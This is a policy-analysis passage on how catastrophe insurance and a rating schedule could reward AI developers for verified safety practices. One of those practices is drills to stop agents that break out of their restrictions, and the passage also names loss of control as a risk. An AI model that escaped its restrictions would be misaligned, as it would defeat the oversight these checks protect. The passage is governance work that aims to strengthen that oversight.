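A discount could favour coalition members over holdouts only if the policy covered losses that the agreement helps to prevent. The policy would need to explicitly cover misuse, loss of control and widespread system failure, and pay people who have no contract with the developer. An outside insurer or reinsurer would also have to bear enough of the loss to care about it. Trout says insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, so a $300 million policy is more likely than a $50 million one to justify a proper inspection.

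The insurer would also have to check what developers do, because a developer could sign an agreement without following it. The table gives examples of practices that an agreement might require and how an insurer could check them.

| Practice | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release and before internal use | Independent experts repeat a sample of the tests |
| Stop agents that break out of their restrictions | Unannounced drills that measure the response time |
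| Share reports of dangerous incidents | Outside investigators search the developer's logs for unreported cases |
| Protect models from theft | A hired team tries to break in |

Fire insurers have long used rating schedules, which give a building or town credit for particular precautions, so the owner can see which improvements would lower the premium. Trout and colleagues recommend developing one for AI agents. It would have to apply the same checks to developers that joined the safety agreement and those that didn't. Otherwise, the discount might reflect how thoroughly the insurer had checked each developer rather than its risk.

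A developer that stayed out of the agreement but adopted every practice on the list would be just as safe as a member and should get the same discount. This is good for the public, but it means the discount rewards the practices and gives developers little reason to join. Members should get a larger discount than equally careful outsiders only if membership itself reduced the risk further. It might do so if members warned one another about new attacks, inspected one another's work, or agreed to wait for the same tests so that none lost customers by being careful.

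The insurer would have to publish enough for outsiders to interpret the price. It could list the catastrophe premium separately from other coverage, along with the limit, the exclusions and the discount for each safety practice, without revealing a developer's test results. It should also announce when a developer loses a discount. If a developer failed a drill in March and lost its discount in April, customers and other coalition members would have a reason to ask what went wrong without waiting for the policy to come up for renewal.
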